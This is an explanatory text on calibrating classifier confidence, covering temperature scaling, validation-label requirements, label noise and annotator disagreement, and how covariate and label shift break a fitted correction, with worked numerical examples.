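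Perhaps the mix of photographs has changed, but an animal with pointed ears is still a cat 75% of the time. Then the probabilities need no correction, and the accuracy is 78%. Or perhaps cats now make up three quarters of the animals, while each species looks the same as before. Then an animal with pointed ears is a cat 90% of the time, an animal without them is a dog only 70% of the time, and the accuracy is 85%. The unlabelled photographs are the same in both cases, so methods that adapt a correction without new labels have to assume one of these explanations, or make some other assumption that determines the correction.

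### Why the training labels cannot stand in

The tens of thousands of labelled examples that most developers used to train their network are little help in estimating its errors on new inputs. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T, and training could already have done that if it lowered the training log-loss. So if training has reached a minimum of the log-loss, the best temperature on the training data is 1, however overconfident the network is on new data. Matrix scaling has the same problem, because a linear map applied after a linear layer is equivalent to a single linear layer.

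If the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss has no minimum and the temperature goes to 0. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a single error prevents this, but the resulting temperature is hardly more useful. If the logit gap is 4 on each of 45,000 training photographs and the network misclassifies one, the best temperature is 4/ln(44,999) = 0.373. This gives a confidence of 0.99998, even if the network is right on only 80% of new photographs.

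In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a small Vision Transformer to tell cars from trucks, making 100 passes over 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, the ECE was below 0.05 on both the training and the test images, although the network still got more than 20% of the test images wrong. By the end, the ECE was close to 0 on the training images but had risen almost to the error rate on the test images. When a network is nearly certain of every answer, its confidence is about 1, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is about equal to its error rate.

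The gap stayed near zero when the network was trained on fresh images throughout. Each image was then new to the network when it first appeared, much like a validation image. Carrell and colleagues found that, for several architectures, the difference in ECE between training and test data was no larger than the difference in error rate. They don't claim that this always holds, and they trained without data augmentation, which most developers use.

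Training labels may be usable for calibration if a network hardly overfits. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a bound on the bias of a binning correction fitted to the training data. The bound has an extra term for overfitting, which depends on how much the network's predictions reveal about which examples it trained on. If this term is small, the training set could give a less biased correction than a separate validation set, because it is much larger. The bound does not support this conclusion for a network that has memorized its training set.

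Several safeguards keep the temperature away from 0 when a network makes no errors on the fitting data. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence. Berta and colleagues mix the corrected probabilities with the uniform distribution, giving the latter a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples. With two classes and 99 examples, this limits the confidence to 0.995. That limit comes from the number of examples, so it would be the same for a network that is 80% accurate on new data. These safeguards make sense for a small validation set that happens to contain no errors, but they can't make up for fitting on labels the network has already learned.

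### Cross-validation when labels are scarce

Setting labelled examples aside means training on fewer of them, which hurts most when there are few to begin with. Platt faced this problem with support vector machines, whose training gives many examples a score of exactly 1 or −1, a pattern that new data don't share. One solution is cross-validation, which Kull and colleagues used on their 231 small problems:

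1. Split the training data into three parts.
2. Train the classifier on two of them, and fit the calibration map to its predictions on the third.
3. Repeat this until each part has served once for fitting the map.
4. Average the predictions of the three calibration maps, as Platt had done.

Every example helps train a classifier and fit a calibration map, but no map is fitted to predictions on examples that its own classifier was trained on. This requires three training runs, which take negligible compute for a small table of measurements but considerable compute for a deep network.

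To fit the calibration map, Kull and colleagues held back 5,000 training images (6,000 for SVHN) for most of their deep networks. Three networks were already trained, so for those they took 5,000 images from the test set. According to *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), holding back training images produces a network that researchers can't compare directly with others trained on the full set. Splitting the test set avoids this problem and still gives unbiased estimates of the log-loss and Brier score, but the estimates are noisier because fewer images remain for measuring them. The paper reduces this noise by fitting the temperature on one half of the test set and measuring on the other, swapping the halves, repeating this with five random splits, and averaging the results.

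### What the same-distribution assumption allows

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a developer can collect labels once and use them to correct the model's confidence on unlabelled inputs. For any fixed temperature, the average log-loss on the validation set is an unbiased estimate of the log-loss in use, and as the validation set grows, the fitted temperature approaches the one that is best in use. A few thousand labelled cases from the first of the three hospitals would show an accuracy of about 80% and give a temperature of about 2.9. That temperature would also suit the hospital's later patients, but the same labels would be misleading in the third hospital.

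The validation data must come from the same distribution as the data in use, but the training data need not, because the fit treats the network as a fixed function. The validation examples must also be independent of the network. Training examples are unsuitable for the fit, even if they come from the right distribution, because the network's weights depend on their labels.

Even then, the assumption guarantees only that the fitted temperature is close to the best one, and the best one may be poor. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) constructs data with overlapping classes, where some inputs could belong to more than one class. It proves that, for a large family of networks that fit such training data perfectly, the predictions are no better than random in the limit, even when the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution.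 This is a worst case, and the experimental results on real image classifiers look far better, but it shows that labels alone can't make up for a correction with too little flexibility.

### Reusing the set that tuned the hyperparameters

Guo and colleagues make one exception to the independence condition by allowing developers to fit the correction on the same validation set they used to tune hyperparameters, which are settings (such as the learning rate) chosen by comparing trained networks. This saves labels but introduces a bias, because the network that scores best on a validation set does so partly by chance.

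Suppose a developer trains 30 networks that all have a true accuracy of 80% and a logit gap of 4 on every prediction, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 validation examples. If their scores vary independently, the winner will score about 82.6% on average. Fitting the temperature on the same examples gives about 2.57 instead of 2.885, so the corrected confidence is 0.826 instead of 0.80. The network is still overconfident by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 18 before the correction. With 5,000 examples, the remaining overconfidence is about 1.2 points. Real candidates tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and the bias should be smaller.

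A theorem from a neighbouring field gives a limit for this kind of bias. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes and uses labelled examples to choose a threshold, so that the set contains the true class in, say, 90% of cases. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, asked how far the real share can move away from 90% if the same n examples also served to choose among m candidates. They proved that the extra deviation is at most

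$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n\,\ln(2m)}}$$

For 30 candidates, the limit is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 2.5 with 5,000. Comparing 300 candidates instead raises the limit only slightly, to 2.9 points with 5,000 examples. The theorem concerns the coverage of prediction sets, not calibration error, and it requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the labelled examples. A search that uses each validation score to decide what to try next doesn't meet that condition.

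*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, gives some direct evidence on how reusing validation data affects calibration. On tabular datasets, they used one validation set to choose the stopping point, pick the best of 30 hyperparameter settings and fit the temperature. Temperature scaling still lowered the test log-loss on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose the best of 300 epochs and fitted the temperature on the same 5,000 images. The test ECE after scaling was about 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100. These figures include miscalibration from every source, so reuse is unlikely to have added much. However, the experiments did not isolate the effect of reuse by refitting the temperature on fresh labels.

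One experiment tested two ways of comparing epochs by their log-loss after temperature scaling. The first fitted the temperature and computed the loss on the same examples, while the second kept the two steps apart with five-fold cross-validation. Both worked equally well, perhaps because temperature scaling has only one parameter to fit.

Maps with more parameters are less forgiving. Zeng and colleagues also measured the deviation in coverage when the labels that set the threshold had already been used to fit a calibration map:

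| Map | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | ImageNet, 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |

Vector scaling has 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. In a further test on ImageNet, the deviation grew as they let more of these parameters vary, and it fell by about half when they raised the number of labels from 6,000 to 10,000. Their general bound is proportional to the square root of (d + 1)/n for d parameters and n labels. With the same labels, the bound is about 71 times as large for Dirichlet calibration with 100 classes, which has 10,100 parameters, as for temperature scaling, which has one.

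Zeng and colleagues did not test Dirichlet calibration, and a penalty such as ODIR should reduce the bias well below what one would expect from the number of parameters. In their experiments, a method that retrains the network's last layer had a deviation of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, which fell to 0.04 when they made the method preserve the order of the classes. Still, a developer who fits a full matrix has more reason to tune the network on different labels, and in any case needs separate labels to measure the result's calibration.

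## How many labelled examples are needed, and what must the labels be like?

Fitting a single temperature takes about a hundred labelled examples if the network is badly miscalibrated and a few thousand if it is only slightly miscalibrated. Corrections that treat classes separately need many more, especially when some classes are rare. More labels reduce the random error in the fit, but they don't remove the error that wrong labels introduce.

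### Parameters and validation sets

Temperature scaling has 1 parameter, vector scaling has 2k, and matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration have k(k + 1). The table compares these numbers with the validation sets that Guo and colleagues used:

| Dataset | Classes | Validation labels | Labels per class | Parameters, vector | Parameters, full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 20 | 110 |
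| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 200 | 2,897 | 14 | 400 | 40,200 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |

A full matrix has 45 labels for each parameter on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it has two parameters for each label, and on ImageNet 40.

A standard result in statistics turns these counts into an expected loss. Suppose a family of maps contains the ideal one, and a developer fits its d independent parameters to n labels by minimising the log-loss. On new data, the log-loss of the fitted map is then above the lowest possible value by about

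$$\frac{d}{2n}$$

on average, provided that n is much larger than d. For a temperature fitted to 5,000 labels, this is 0.0001. A more flexible map pays off only if it removes more miscalibration than its extra parameters cost.

The results in *Structured Matrix Scaling* agree fairly well with this formula. On CIFAR-10, a full matrix has 80 more independent parameters than vector scaling, so its log-loss should be 0.008 higher with 5,000 labels. When Berta and colleagues fitted both without a penalty, it was 0.006 higher on average over five networks. On ImageNet, vector scaling has 1,998 more independent parameters than temperature scaling, so its log-loss should be 0.040 higher with 25,000 labels. It was 0.042 higher for one network and 0.032 higher for the other. With a penalty on the same parameters, vector scaling had a log-loss 0.002 lower than temperature scaling for both networks.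 The parameter count therefore overstates how many labels a well-regularised map needs.

### How precise is a fitted temperature?

In the first hospital from the previous section, a two-class network has a logit gap of 4 on every prediction and is right 80% of the time. Fitting the temperature makes the confidence equal to the network's accuracy on the validation set. The random error in the corrected confidence is therefore the same as the random error in that accuracy, which has a standard error of

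$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

| Labels | Standard error | Corrected confidence within one standard error | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 2.41 to 3.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.787 to 0.813 | 2.73 to 3.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.794 to 0.806 | 2.81 to 2.96 |

About one validation set in three gives a value outside these ranges. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

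For a real network, whose logits vary, a developer can estimate the precision from the second derivative of the log-loss with respect to β = 1/T, which is the average variance of the logits under the corrected probabilities. The standard error of β is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times \text{average variance}}}$$

if the corrected probabilities are about right. In the hospital, the two logits differ by 4 and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the variance is 4² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.56. With 100 labels, the standard error of β is 0.0625, which corresponds to the same 0.04 in confidence.

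Whether 100 labels are enough depends on how far off the network's uncorrected confidence is. In this hospital it is 18 percentage points too high, so a correction that is off by 4 points is still a large improvement. If it had been 0.81, only one point too high, a temperature fitted to 100 labels would usually have made it worse. At this accuracy, correcting a one-point error does more good than harm on average only with more than 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 labels.

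### Rare classes

Examples from every class help fit a temperature, but the intercept for one class depends mainly on the examples of that class. Suppose a developer fits only this intercept, which multiplies the odds of the class by a constant, and the validation set contains m examples of the class. The standard error of the intercept is then at least 1/√m. With 100 examples, the constant is uncertain by about 10%, and with 5 examples it could easily be off by a factor of 1.5.

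If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a validation set of 5,000 patients contains about 5 cases. Finding 100 cases would take about 100,000 patients. A developer can instead collect extra cases, but must give them less weight in the fit to match their real frequency. Otherwise, the fitted intercept will make the predicted probability of the disease too high.

There is even less data for the off-diagonal entries of a matrix, which describe how pairs of classes affect each other. A network that gets 28% of CIFAR-100 photographs wrong makes about 1,400 mistakes on 5,000 validation photographs, but there are 9,900 ordered pairs of classes. Most pairs therefore have no mistakes, so full matrices need a strong penalty such as ODIR.

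A validation set can also lack some classes entirely. In *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration*, Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2025) studied this problem when labels stay on users' devices and each device has a skewed mix of classes. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated devices and fitted histogram binning on each one. The correction raised accuracy on a device's own photographs but greatly lowered it on the whole dataset. Binning gives a probability of zero to any class for which the device has no examples.

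### Validation sets without errors

An accurate network may well make no mistakes on a small validation set, which sends the fitted temperature to 0 and the confidence to 1. A network that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. Mattei and Loureiro point out that this certainty might be justified if the input fully determines the class and the network has learned that relationship, but they consider it more realistic that the validation set was too small. In that case, temperature scaling makes the network more overconfident.

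The third hospital, where the network is right 99% of the time with a logit gap of 4, shows how the remedies compare. Suppose all 100 validation predictions are correct:

| Remedy | Confidence | Log-loss on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | infinite |
| Forbid temperatures below 1 | 0.982 | 0.058 |
| Mix with the uniform distribution, weight 1/(n + 1) | 0.995 | 0.058 |
| Smooth the labels | 0.990 | 0.056 |

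Platt used label smoothing for his two-class method in 1999. Here it replaces the target of 1 for a correct answer with (N + 1)/(N + 2), where N is the number of correct answers, so 100 correct answers give a target of 101/102. All three remedies work well in this example, but forbidding temperatures below 1 also prevents a developer from correcting an underconfident network, such as the brain-scan classifiers whose best temperature averaged 0.62.

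With a full matrix, a similar failure can occur even if the network makes many mistakes. The matrix can change predictions, so it may remove nearly all the mistakes on the validation set, and the validation log-loss then keeps falling as the matrix entries grow. This probably happened on CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling without a penalty raised the test log-loss of five networks by 8 to 38. A log-loss that high means the map gave the true class a probability of almost zero on many photographs.

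### Experiments with validation sets of different sizes

*Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) varied the number of validation labels for four combinations of network and dataset, and ran each experiment five times. Temperature scaling gave unstable results with few labels, but the temperature it chose approached the best one as the number of labels grew.

*Structured Matrix Scaling* and *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) both suggest that extra labels do little to improve a map with one parameter. The second paper varied the number of validation labels for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and averaged the ECE over five runs. Every method did poorly with very few labels, and temperature scaling stopped improving at a moderate number. The paper's own method, which sets the temperature for each input from the gap between its two highest logits, kept improving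 and ended with the lowest ECE. Another method that gives each input its own temperature was unstable with a medium number of labels. On 104 two-class tabular datasets, *Structured Matrix Scaling* compared temperature scaling with maps that add an intercept or a squared term. All three did about equally well with few labels, and the map with the squared term did better with many.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) varied the share of data held out in four settings with different kinds of network. Small shares gave unstable temperatures, and large shares made the networks worse because fewer examples remained for training. The fitted temperature improves little beyond a few thousand labels, so developers who use temperature scaling have little reason to hold out more than that to fit it.

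### Checking takes more labels than fitting

Measuring how well calibrated the corrected network is requires another set of labels, often a larger one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, by Kumar and colleagues, compares how many labels two kinds of correction need. To reduce the calibration error to ε, a map with few parameters needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε², provided that some map in the family is good enough. Histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε², because it estimates a separate frequency for each bin.

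Checking calibration has the same problem as histogram binning. The usual estimate of the squared calibration error takes the squared gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin and averages these over the bins, weighted by size. As with the ECE, random variation in the labels inflates this estimate. For a perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy of 80% in every bin, its expected value is

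$$\frac{0.16\,B}{n}$$

With 15 bins and 1,000 labels, a perfectly calibrated model has an apparent squared calibration error of 0.0024, equivalent to an error of 4.9 percentage points. A temperature fitted to 1,000 labels in the first hospital typically gives confidences that are off by only 1.3 points.

Meteorologists had already developed a better estimate, which subtracts the expected contribution of random variation from each bin. If a bin contains n_s labels and a share ȳ of its answers is correct, its contribution becomes

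$$\frac{n_s}{n}\left[(\bar{y} - \text{confidence})^2 - \frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n_s - 1}\right]$$

After the correction, the estimate for each bin is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors of different bins partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed grows with √B for the corrected estimate and with B for the usual one, where B is the number of bins. For 100 bins, these factors are 10 and 100, ignoring constants. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the corrected estimate was closer than the usual one to the error measured on all 7,000 evaluation images, especially with many bins or few labels.

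Both estimates apply to models with a limited number of distinct outputs. Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration produce a continuous range of probabilities, so binning can hide part of their error however many labels there are. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the corrected probabilities. Their method fits a function with few parameters, sorts its outputs into bins of equal count, and replaces each output with its bin's average. These averages vary less than averages of labels would, so the method needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² + B. With 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. The disadvantage is that all inputs in a bin receive the same probability.

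Showing only that a correction helps takes far fewer labels. At the first hospital, temperature scaling lowers the log-loss by 0.318. With 100 test labels, the standard error of this difference is about 0.10, so the improvement would usually be clear.

### Wrong labels

Random errors in the labels make a network look less accurate than it is. If 10% of the labels in the first hospital are wrong at random, the network agrees with the label on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of patients, and the fitted temperature rises from 2.885 to 3.82. The corrected confidence is then 0.74 instead of 0.80, and collecting more labels with the same error rate does not fix this. An error rate of 1% lowers the confidence by 0.6 percentage points, about the same as the standard error with 5,000 labels.

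The problem is worse for very accurate networks. If a two-class network is right 99% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, it appears to be wrong on 5.9% of inputs instead of 1%. Label errors that aren't random can have the opposite effect. If the annotators and the network both mistake foxes for dogs, the network appears more accurate than it is, and the fitted temperature is too low.

*Attended Temperature Scaling* also randomly corrupted 10% to 50% of the labels in tests on four combinations of network and dataset. Temperature scaling failed to find the best temperature even with few wrong labels. The paper uses this result to promote its own, more robust method, but the arithmetic above leads to the same conclusion.

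A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for it. In the hospital, if the model's predictions match 74% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong, the model's true accuracy is (0.74 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 80%. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) extends this idea to many classes with a noise matrix, which gives the probability that an example of one class is labelled as another. The method groups the validation examples by confidence, estimates each group's accuracy under clean labels, and chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these estimates.

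With this correction, the hospital needs almost twice as many labels as it would with clean ones to reach the same precision. The correction also depends on the assumed error rate. If only 5% of the labels were wrong but the developer assumed 10%, the corrected confidence would be 0.84.

### Labels that hide disagreement

Annotators sometimes disagree because the input is ambiguous, but datasets often record only the majority's answer, which removes this uncertainty from the labels. Suppose 80% of annotators would choose the network's predicted class for every photograph. The majority label then always matches the prediction, so the validation set contains no errors and the fitted temperature goes to 0. If each label instead comes from one randomly chosen annotator, 80% of the labels match the predictions, and the corrected confidence is 0.8.

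*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured how much the choice of labels matters. It used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary validation data with a single label per example, and another to the distribution of human answers on half of the test set. Dogah then compared the two on the other half, using the Brier score against the human distribution, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

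The temperature fitted to the human answers was higher in all nine combinations of network and dataset. For three image classifiers, it was about 1.3 times as high, and the Brier score was better by only 0.002 to 0.003. For the language models, it was roughly 2 to 3.5 times as high and the differences were much larger. ChaosNLI has two parts, drawn from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI:

| Source | Model | Accuracy | ECE, single labels | ECE, human answers | Brier score, single labels | Brier score, human answers |
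|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.748 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| SNLI | BERT-base | 0.712 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| SNLI | BERT-large | 0.534 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| MNLI | DistilBERT | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.041 | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| MNLI | BERT-base | 0.531 | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| MNLI | BERT-large | 0.523 | 0.149 | 0.054 | 0.232 | 0.158 |

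Dogah attributes the gap to the single labels, but part of it probably comes from a difference between the examples. ChaosNLI consists of unusually ambiguous sentence pairs, while the validation data were ordinary ones. If the labels were the only cause, the temperature fitted to single labels should do better on ECE, which compares confidence with a single correct answer, but it did worse in five of the six cases.

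The study also reports that the gap grows with model size on the SNLI part. But the largest model there was also by far the least accurate, and on the MNLI part the order was reversed. Dogah treats the MNLI result as inconclusive because accuracy was near chance, although chance accuracy with three classes is only about a third.

The distribution of human answers is the right target only when human judgement defines the correct answer. If a biopsy can settle whether a tumour is malignant, disagreement between doctors is label noise, and the network's confidence should match the biopsy results.

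Where human judgement defines the answer, Dogah recommends collecting several annotations per example and fitting the correction to their distribution. For temperature scaling, one annotation per example is enough if the annotator is chosen at random, because the expected average log-loss is then the same as with the full distribution. For a fixed number of annotations, labelling more examples once each gives a more precise temperature than labelling fewer examples several times.

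## Why does a fitted correction go wrong when the data change?

A fitted correction reflects how often a network was right at each output on one set of examples, and those frequencies can differ on other data. Labelling more of the original data doesn't help with this. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, points out that definitions of calibration usually refer to one distribution, so a classifier calibrated on it is unlikely to stay calibrated on others. Below, the source data are the examples a developer fits the correction on, and the target data are those the network receives in use.

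### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Take a service that reads chest X-rays and gives each one a probability of pneumonia.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, the service might sign up a hospital with older patients, whose scans are more often hard to read, but any particular scan would still be as likely to show pneumonia as before. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) also gives the example of a robot exploring a new environment.

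Label shift is a change in the class frequencies while the inputs within each class stay the same. In an example from Moreo, a pandemic makes a viral pneumonia more common. Infected and healthy lungs each look the same on a scan as before, but a larger share of the scans show infected lungs.

Concept shift is a change in how labels relate to inputs. For example, a new guideline might narrow the definition of pneumonia, so some scans that used to count as pneumonia no longer do. The patients and their scans may be the same as before.

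| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | The mix of scans | How likely a given scan is to show pneumonia |
| Label | How common pneumonia is | What scans look like with and without pneumonia |
| Concept | Which scans count as pneumonia | Possibly the scans themselves |

Label shift usually also changes the correct probability of a diagnosis for a given scan. For example, a faint shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia during a pandemic than before it. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, associate label shift with problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with problems where the input causes the label.

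Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift, so the new hospital may have both older patients and more pneumonia. Researchers also disagree about which name applies. Moreo argues that one method published as a remedy for covariate shift addresses label shift instead, because only the class frequencies change in its setting.

### How covariate shift changes the ideal calibration map

Covariate shift might seem harmless to a correction. The frozen network still gives each scan the same output, and each scan is still as likely to show pneumonia. But many different scans receive the same output, and a calibration map has to treat them all alike. The ideal calibration map gives them the average of their true class probabilities:

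$$\mu_i(q) = \sum_{x:\, \hat p(x) = q} \underbrace{P(Y = i \mid X = x)}_{\text{stays the same}} \; \underbrace{P\big(X = x \mid \hat p(X) = q\big)}_{\text{depends on the mix of inputs}}$$

For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral. Covariate shift doesn't change the first factor, but it can change the second, and with it the average. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the ideal map stays the same under covariate shift if and only if this average stays the same at every output.

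For a numerical example, take a two-class network whose predicted class always has a logit 4 higher than the other one. Some inputs are easy, and the network is right on 95% of them. Others are hard, and it is right on only 50%. In the source data 90% of the inputs are easy, so the accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

and the fitted temperature is 4/ln(0.905/0.095) = 1.775, which gives every prediction a confidence of 90.5%. In the target data only 40% are easy:

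| | Source data, 90% easy | Target data, 40% easy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 68% |
| Confidence without correction | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Confidence at T = 1.775 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Best temperature | 1.775 | 5.31 |
| Log-loss without correction | 0.398 | 1.298 |
| Log-loss at T = 1.775 | 0.314 | 0.821 |
| Log-loss at the best temperature | 0.314 | 0.627 |

The network is now overconfident by 22.5 percentage points, although the easy and hard inputs are each as difficult as before. The old temperature still helps, because without it the network would be overconfident by 30 points. If all the target inputs were easy instead, accuracy would be 95%. The corrected confidence would then be 4.5 points too low, while the uncorrected confidence would be only 3.2 points too high.

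Even the best temperature for the target data gives every prediction a confidence of 68%, which is right on average but too low for the easy inputs and too high for the hard ones. Dirichlet calibration would do no better here, because every prediction for a given class has the same output vector, whether the input is easy or hard. The outputs are also the same before and after the change, so they can't be used to detect it.

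Difficulty seems to matter in practice too. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) identifies it as an important factor when corrections fail on shifted data.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show the same effect in a simulation. They drew source and target points from normal distributions with different covariances and kept the relation between position and label the same. They then trained a small network on source points and corrected it with isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. Among points with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of source points were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly 100% of target points were. On the target data, the corrected network could be even worse calibrated than the uncorrected one.

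### How exposed is a network to covariate shift?

How much damage covariate shift can do depends on how much the true probabilities differ among inputs with the same output. In the example they are 95% and 50%, so the accuracy can be anywhere between the two, depending on the mix of inputs. If they were 91% and 90%, changing the mix could move the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities differ among cases given the same score. In one of its examples, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, but only 20% of the other subgroup do. For the overall rate to be 60%, the two subgroups must be the same size. If the first shrank to a quarter of the group, the true rate would fall to 0.25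 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40%, and the reported 0.6 would be too high.

The grouping loss is part of the refinement error, which no calibration map can reduce. The rest of that error would remain even for a perfect model, because some inputs don't determine their class. For the easy and hard inputs in the source data, the Brier score after temperature scaling is 0.172. All of this is refinement error, and 0.036 of it is grouping loss.

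A developer can estimate part of the grouping loss from labelled source data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues take inputs with similar scores, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the class frequencies between regions. If the score is 0.7 but the frequency is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another, the classifier has grouping loss. The estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably when the data had shifted.

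### When does calibration survive covariate shift?

A model that already gives the true class probabilities for every input stays calibrated under any covariate shift. All inputs with the output q then have true class probabilities q, so their average is q whatever the mix of inputs. This condition is much stronger than calibration, and it must also hold for the new inputs, including kinds that were rare or absent in training. Pampari and Ermon mention this exception and avoid it in their simulation by training the network on limited data.

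A correction to a miscalibrated network can also stay accurate when the mix of inputs changes. In a simulation from *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), the input is a single number x between −1 and 1. The true probability of class 1 is σ(x), but the model reports σ(5x). Each input has its own output, so the correction doesn't have to average over different inputs, and a temperature of 5 makes every probability exact for any mix of them. A network that turns a photograph into a few probabilities will usually give many different photographs nearly the same output, so its correction has to average over them.

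Dong and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs 1 and −1 both receive a probability of 0.75 for class 1, although the true probability is 0.5 for both. Among the inputs with this output, 73% are at −1 in the source data and 73% are at 1 in the target data. The correct value is 0.5 in both data sets because the two inputs have the same true probability.

Even if the ideal map stays the same, the best temperature can change. In an example from the section on temperature scaling, half the inputs had a logit gap of 2 and an accuracy of 70%, and the other half had a gap of 6 and an accuracy of 80%. The fitted temperature of 3.88 was a compromise between the two. Suppose that 90% of the target inputs have a gap of 2 and that the accuracy at each gap stays the same. The best compromise is now 2.84. If the developer keeps the old temperature, the ECE rises from about 0.05 to 0.07. A map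 that corrected each gap separately would not need to change.

### Label shift changes only the intercept

Suppose a network reports a calibrated probability of 0.8 that a patient has a certain condition, on source data in which half of the patients have it. The odds are 4 to 1. If only 10% of the target patients have the condition, and patients with and without it look the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the change in the odds of the condition itself:

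$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.5/0.5} = \frac{4}{9} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P(\text{condition}) = \frac{4}{13} \approx 0.31$$

For any number of classes, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the same rule. Each calibrated probability p_i is multiplied by the ratio of the new class frequency π′_i to the old one π_i, and the results are divided by their sum:

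$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, \pi'_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\, \pi'_j/\pi_j}$$

In the Dirichlet map, this changes only the intercept. Garg and colleagues note that under label shift the distribution of any function of the input, such as the network's output, stays the same within each class. The matrix W depends only on those distributions, so it stays the same too. The class frequencies enter the map only through the term ln π_j in each intercept, whose new value is

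$$b'_j = b_j + \ln \pi'_j - \ln \pi_j$$

In the two-class example, the intercept for the condition changes by ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 and the other intercept by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. Together, these changes lower the log-odds of the condition by ln 9, or 2.20, for every patient.

A temperature can't make this change. It moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it, so it could never turn 0.8 into 0.31. Suppose the network reports either 0.8 or 0.2 for each patient, and both are calibrated on the source data:

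| Reported probability | Share of patients, source | Frequency of the condition, source | Share of patients, target | Frequency of the condition, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 74% | 2.7% |

On the target data, the network is right 31% of the time when it predicts the condition and 97.3% of the time when it rules it out. It is still right on 80% of patients overall, and its confidence is still 0.8 for each, so the ECE is zero. The best temperature is therefore 1, even with unlimited labelled target data. But the network gives the condition an average probability of 35.6%, when only 10% of the patients have it. Changing the intercept corrects the probabilities for both predictions and lowers the log-loss from 0.500 to 0.252.

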